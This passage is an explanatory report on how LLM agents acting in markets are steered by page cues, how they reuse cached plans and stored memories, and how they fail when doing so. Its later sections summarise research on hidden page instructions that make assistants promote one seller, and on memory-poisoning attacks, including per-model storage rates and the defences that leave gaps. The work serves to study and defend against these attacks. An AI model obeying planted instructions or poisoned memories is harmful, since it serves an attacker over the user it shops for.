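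Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is a simulated market in which language models act for both synthetic customers and synthetic businesses. The customers' agents search for businesses, ask questions, sometimes negotiate, and pay. According to Affonso, agents in this market favoured the first offer they received so strongly that responding quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of offering better quality. A business could exploit this by answering at once with a mediocre offer.

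Agents can do well in markets where nobody tries to steer them. In *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025), 20 copies of the same model traded a share that paid 0.7 per period on average, while cash earned 5% interest, so the share was worth 0.7 / 0.05 = 14. Prices stayed close to this value in markets of Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o, while human traders produced large bubbles. But the agents could work out the share's value from the rules of the game, whereas a shopping agent has to rely on information that a seller may have written.

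Some page content is meant to control the agent rather than persuade it, for instance through hidden instructions. Buecheler and colleagues cite earlier work in which specially written pages made commercial search assistants promote one seller's products and discredit competitors'. As more sellers did this, the assistants recommended every product less often, so all the sellers were worse off even though each had a reason to join in. Preselected products and satisfaction labels are harder to filter out than this kind of content because, as Halimeh and colleagues point out, they are routine in web design.

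### What reduces steering

Telling the agent what the user cares about strongly affects its choices. When Cherep, Ma and colleagues told the agent that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, the effect of the cues almost disappeared, while ratings and prices still mattered.

But this works by changing the agent's priorities, which can cause new problems. In a few cases the cues had the opposite effect, and the agent avoided recommended products. A user who gives this instruction also loses the benefit of honest reviews. An agent told that the budget is tight may buy a badly rated lamp to save a few cents. The instructions in the experiment didn't include any amounts, so it's unclear whether an instruction such as "pay up to $5 more for an extra half star" would lead to better tradeoffs.

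More reasoning helps with some cues but not others. In the basket game, GPT-5 took the default 99% of the time with minimal reasoning. With medium reasoning, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet took it less often than people did. That isn't necessarily an improvement, because the default was usually a good basket. When the cheaper numbers belonged to a less valuable prize, all three models started with them more often than people did, however much they reasoned.

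In the grocery shop, high reasoning made the models slightly less likely to keep the preselected product and slightly more likely to choose the one with the satisfaction label. Halimeh and colleagues expected this, because a label gives the model a reason to weigh and a preselection works best on an agent that doesn't think about it. The larger models accounted for most of the drop in keeping the preselected product, and the smaller models for most of the rise in choosing the labelled one. Cherep, Maes and Singh tried asking models to think step by step and showing them examples of human play, but neither removed the excess sensitivity to cues.

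Some cues help agents, and a developer would want to preserve an agent's ability to use them. In another version of the basket game, the researchers uncovered six numbers for free at the start. When they picked three of the six using a model of how people search, instead of picking all six at random, GPT-5's average score rose from 172 to 180 points and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's from 167 to 173.

The effect of order is easier to correct. A developer can show the agent each pair in both orders, as Buchanan and Foster did, and treat a change of answer as a tie. This doubles the cost of the comparison, but decision models are so cheap that the increase matters little. In the grocery experiment, using them to buy all six products cost about a tenth of a cent. Swapping the order doesn't correct for a misleading description, because the description stays with the product.

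## What happens when agents reuse stored plans and memories?

An agent that stores its past work can carry a mistake, or someone else's trick, into many later tasks, whereas a misleading label on a product page affects an agent only while it is reading that page. Developers still build agents that reuse past work because planning every task from scratch with a large model is slow and expensive, and many tasks resemble earlier ones.

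### From a finished task to a template

Zhang, Wornow and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Plan Caching*, describe a system that answers questions about companies' financial reports. A large, expensive model plans the work, and a small model looks up facts in the documents. The first question asks for Costco's working capital ratio in 2019, which is its current assets divided by its current liabilities. The large model asks for the two totals, gets $23,485 million and $23,237 million, and calculates 1.01. The system then turns this work into a template and reuses it:

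1. **Strip out the details.** A program drops the long reasoning from the log, and a cheap model removes names and numbers. This leaves "get total current assets and total current liabilities, then divide the first by the second".
2. **Store the template under a key.** Here the key is "working capital ratio", which a cheap model extracted from the question.
3. **Retrieve it.** A question about Best Buy in 2021 produces the same key, so the system fetches the template instead of calling the large model.
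4. **Fill in the blanks.** A small model inserts the new company and year, gets the two totals and calculates 12,540 / 10,521 = 1.19.

If no key matches, the large model plans from scratch, and a successful plan becomes a new template.

*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) does something similar for agents that use websites. The agent turns a request to buy dry cat food on Amazon into a routine for finding any product there, with a blank for the product's name. It can also build longer routines from shorter ones. For example, a routine for finding a place on a map later became the first part of one for finding the place's zip code.

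### Deciding by similar cases

Programs that adapt old solutions to new problems are much older than language models, and researchers call this approach case-based reasoning. In 1995, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler turned the idea into a theory of choice called case-based decision theory. Their agent remembers cases (q, a, r), where q is a past problem, a is the action it took and r is the result. For a new problem p, it gives each action the score

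U(a) = Σ s(p, q) × u(r)

The sum runs over the remembered cases in which the agent took action a. u(r) is how good the result was, and s(p, q) is how similar the two problems are. *A Graph-based Similarity Function for CBDT* (2021) notes that s(p, q) is never negative. Unlike expected utility, the score requires no probabilities.

Suppose the shopping agent has to order a floor lamp. It once bought a desk lamp from Shop A (similarity 0.8), which gained the user $30. It also bought a kettle there (similarity 0.3), which lost $20, and a wall lamp from Shop B (similarity 0.6), which gained $25. Shop A scores 0.8 × 30 − 0.3 × 20 = 18 and Shop B scores 0.6 × 25 = 15, so the agent chooses A. If each score were divided by the total similarity of that shop's past purchases, A would score 16.4 and B 25, so the agent would choose B. The plain sum favours actions with a longer record of good results.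 An action the agent has never tried scores 0, so the agent may stay with a familiar shop as long as that shop's score is positive, much like a satisficer.

A plan cache with exact matching uses a crude version of this formula, in which similarity is 1 if the keys match and 0 otherwise. The cache stores only plans that succeeded, so past failures never count against a plan.

### What reuse gains

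Zhang and colleagues tested their system on FinanceBench, a set of questions about financial documents, using GPT-4o as the large planner and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the small one.

| Planning method | Cost | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Large model plans every task | $4.03 | 91% |
| Templates, keys must match exactly | $1.86 | 85.5% |
| Templates, keys over 80% similar | $1.15 | 83% |
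| Templates, keys over 60% similar | $0.93 | 77% |
| Small model plans every task | $0.21 | 54% |

Across all the benchmarks, using templates with exact matching halved costs on average and kept 96.6% of the accuracy achieved by using the large planner every time. It also cut the total running time by 27% on 100 of the FinanceBench questions. The savings depend on how often tasks recur. The system found a template for 46% of the questions overall, but for only 14% of the first fifth, when it had stored few templates.

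Reuse can also help an agent succeed more often. *Agent Workflow Memory* reports that an agent with stored routines solved 35.5% of the 812 website tasks in WebArena, compared with 23.5% for BrowserGym, the best earlier agent that used no human knowledge of the sites. BrowserGym also read the pages' code, which the agent with routines didn't. Without the code, BrowserGym solved 15% of the tasks and took 7.9 steps on average, compared with 5.9 for the agent with routines. Many WebArena tasks are variations on one another, which makes reuse easier, so the researchers also tested a subset without such repeats. The agent with routines solved 33.2% of these, and BrowserGym without the code solved 20.5%.

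*AgenticCache* (2026) describes agents in simulated physical environments that reuse common sequences of plan steps while a language model checks and updates the stored steps in the background. The paper reports that, on average, success rates rose by 22%, delays fell by 65% and the models processed half as much text.

### Similar words, different tasks

The FinanceBench table also shows that accuracy falls when retrieval accepts matches that are too loose. When keys only had to be over 60% similar, the system reused templates on 18 more questions per 100 and got 8.5 more per 100 wrong. If its other answers stayed the same, nearly half of the extra reuses turned a right answer into a wrong one. Poker programs that play similar hands alike lose money for much the same reason.

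Reusing a stored answer can be unsafe even when the new question is worded identically to the old one. A user who asks for today's cheapest lamp on Monday and again on Friday needs two different answers. *Evaluating Temporal Semantic Caching and Workflow Optimization in Agentic Plan-Execute Pipelines* (2026) points out that a cache keyed only on the question can't detect that a stored answer is out of date.

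*STRATA* (2026) describes a more extreme failure in ScienceWorld, a text-based game about school science. For tasks about finding living things, an agent's memory supplied a procedure for a goal that looked similar but was the opposite. The agent followed it word for word and scored −100 with one model and −80 with another, while an agent without memory solved the task. Adding links between experiences with opposing goals raised the ScienceWorld score from 78.7 to 89.8 when people placed the links, and to 96.7 when a rule placed them.

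A template can also fail because it leaves something out. Suppose the shopping agent has bought several lamps for a user in Chicago and stored this plan: "search for [item], keep listings with at least four stars and under [price], choose the cheapest that arrives by [date], send it to [address]". The user now wants a lamp for their sister in Lyon. The agent retrieves the plan and fills in every blank correctly, but it orders a lamp that works only on American voltage because the plan doesn't include a voltage check.

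The original plan never mentioned voltage because every lamp in the earlier searches worked in Chicago, so the template didn't include it either. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) reports similar failures in coding agents, which sometimes stuck to familiar workflows that violated a new task's requirements.

Whether reuse is worthwhile depends on how often the template omits something an order requires. Suppose the template saves 30 cents of planning per order, but one order in 100 has a requirement that it omits, and the user then loses $40. Over 100 orders, reuse saves $30 and loses $40. If the agent instead spends 5 cents per order comparing the request with the template and catches four out of five such problems, it still saves $30 on planning but spends $5 on checks and loses $8 on average, for a net gain of $17.

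### How one mistake becomes many

Stored mistakes can spread even when the agent retrieves the right kind of task. Xiong, Lin and colleagues found in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) that the more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. This behaviour, which they call experience-following, helps if the stored output is correct, but if that output is wrong, the agent tends to repeat the error, store the result and later copy that too.

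A made-up example shows how errors can build up. Suppose an agent makes a mistake 5% of the time after retrieving a correct record and 80% of the time after retrieving a wrong one. If it stores everything, its long-run error rate e satisfies

e = 0.05 × (1 − e) + 0.8 × e

which gives e = 20%, four times the rate with a perfect memory. If a filter keeps half of the wrong results out of memory, the rate settles at about 8%.

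Xiong and colleagues tested several filters on three agents that ran on GPT-4o-mini. One answered questions about medical records, one planned short driving routes and one identified attacks on a network. The table shows how often the agents succeeded.

| What the agent stored | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only its starting examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every result | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
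| Results that an automatic check approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Results that passed a comparison with the true answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| The same, after deleting records that led to poor results | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |

Storing every new record led to worse results than storing none. Deleting records helped because some correct ones were still poor guides to other tasks. The researchers could also delete rarely used records with little harm. Together, the two kinds of deletion cut the medical agent's memory from 1,012 records to 248, and its accuracy was still 42.9%.

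The best results came from using the true answers to decide which records to keep, but a working agent seldom has those answers. A shopping agent, for example, may not learn that a lamp was unsuitable until days after ordering it. When the researchers also used the automatic check to decide what to delete, the network agent's accuracy fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, partly because the check sometimes caused it to delete good records. Still, a developer can read and remove a bad record, which is much harder to do with a shortcut in a model's weights.

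### Full records or general lessons

Some agents also write general rules from their records. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) compares the two kinds of memory using three open models on household, shopping and science tasks. On average, agents succeeded 53.5% of the time when they stored full records, 49.0% when they stored rules and 49.3% when they stored both. A basic agent without stored experience averaged about 41%, so memory helped overall.

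The researchers suggest that deleting a bad rule may not get rid of it, because the agent can derive it again from the log of wrong actions the rule caused. They found links between old and new faulty rules that fit this explanation but don't prove it.

Their alternative is for the agent to write guidance for the current task and then discard it, keeping only the records. This raised the average success rate to 59.9%. The agent chooses what kind of guidance to write partly by averaging its past rewards, giving more weight to those from similar tasks, a method close to Gilboa and Schmeidler's formula. In household tasks with Llama 4 Scout, agents that discarded the guidance succeeded 54.7% of the time, compared with 26.7% for agents that stored it. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, the gap was much smaller, at 96.0% compared with 92.7%.

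Agents may also make little use of general lessons. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, altered what agents retrieved. Replacing past records with irrelevant ones usually lowered performance a lot. Replacing the lessons with irrelevant text or meaningless symbols often made little difference, even in a system that supplied only lessons. Larger models performed better but had the same tendency.

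In the FinanceBench experiment, templates beat complete logs by 85.5% to 72%, which seems to conflict with these results. But those templates contained specific steps rather than general advice, and the model reading the logs was small. *STRATA* argues that specific procedures are both more useful and more dangerous than abstract lessons because an agent can carry them out directly.

### Do stronger models check first?

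Nobody seems to have directly tested whether stronger models check a retrieved plan against the new task before using it. According to *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026), most memory systems pass on past experience without explicitly testing whether its assumptions still hold, so any such check is left to the model.

The closest evidence comes from *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026), which studied agents playing games without instructions. The agents wrote scripts to work out each game, and every new level could invalidate what they had learned. In three runs with Claude Opus 5, the agent cleared at least 179 of the 183 levels. It seldom reused a script from an earlier level unchanged. In one game, it wrote a new simulator that kept five functions for the general rules and replaced four that described the old level.

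So a strong model can separate lasting rules from temporary details. But the researchers, who also tested weaker models, found that the agent carried a fixed number into a level where it was wrong in three runs of one game. The agent fixed this by turning the number into an input that it had to supply again for each level. The same fix would add a [voltage] blank to the lamp template, but somebody would first have to realise that voltage can vary.

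Agents in the games also had a reason to check, because each move lowered the score but running a script on past moves did not. A shopping agent that reuses plans to save money has an incentive to skip checks. Xiong and colleagues found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 followed stored driving records much as GPT-4o-mini did, but all three models are now old. In *STRATA*, the memory system supplied the right warning in all three trap tasks, but success still depended on whether the model acted on it.

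### Planted memories

People who can influence what an agent stores can plant misleading memories. A planted memory has an effect only if the agent stores it, retrieves it in a later task and acts differently because of it. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) measured the first step, how often planted memories were stored, using six models and three prompt-based defences. The table gives the results for memories meant to change how the model behaves.

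| Model | Simple warning | Optimised warning | Marking untrusted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 0% | 70% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95% | 1% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 87% | 6% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 89% | 0.4% | 79% |

The optimised warning worked well, but the attacks were not designed to get around the defences. Go programs that beat old attackers often lost to newly trained ones, so the rates could rise if an attacker studies the warning. A model that refused to store anything would also score 0%, so developers need to check how many useful memories a warning blocks.

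An agent that retrieves a memory planted by an attacker doesn't always act on it. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), an agent running on GLM-5.3-Flash retrieved planted memories in every later task but did what the attacker wanted in only 15% of them. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna with the same memory system retrieved planted memories in 72% of tasks and did what the attacker wanted in 46%.

Attack success rates vary widely with the test. *MemForm* (2026) reports that attacks on GLM-5.2 succeeded on an average of 69% of eligible multiple-choice questions, compared with a normal error rate of 1.7%. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) cites earlier claims of over 95% success at planting memories and over 70% at changing behaviour on most datasets, but notes that those tests used largely idealised conditions.

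Filters designed to catch hidden instructions offer only partial protection. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) tested four such defences and found that all left gaps, because a planted memory can look like legitimate content. For example, a false note that the user prefers a certain shop may contain no suspicious instruction, and a filter would need information about the user's real preference to reject it.
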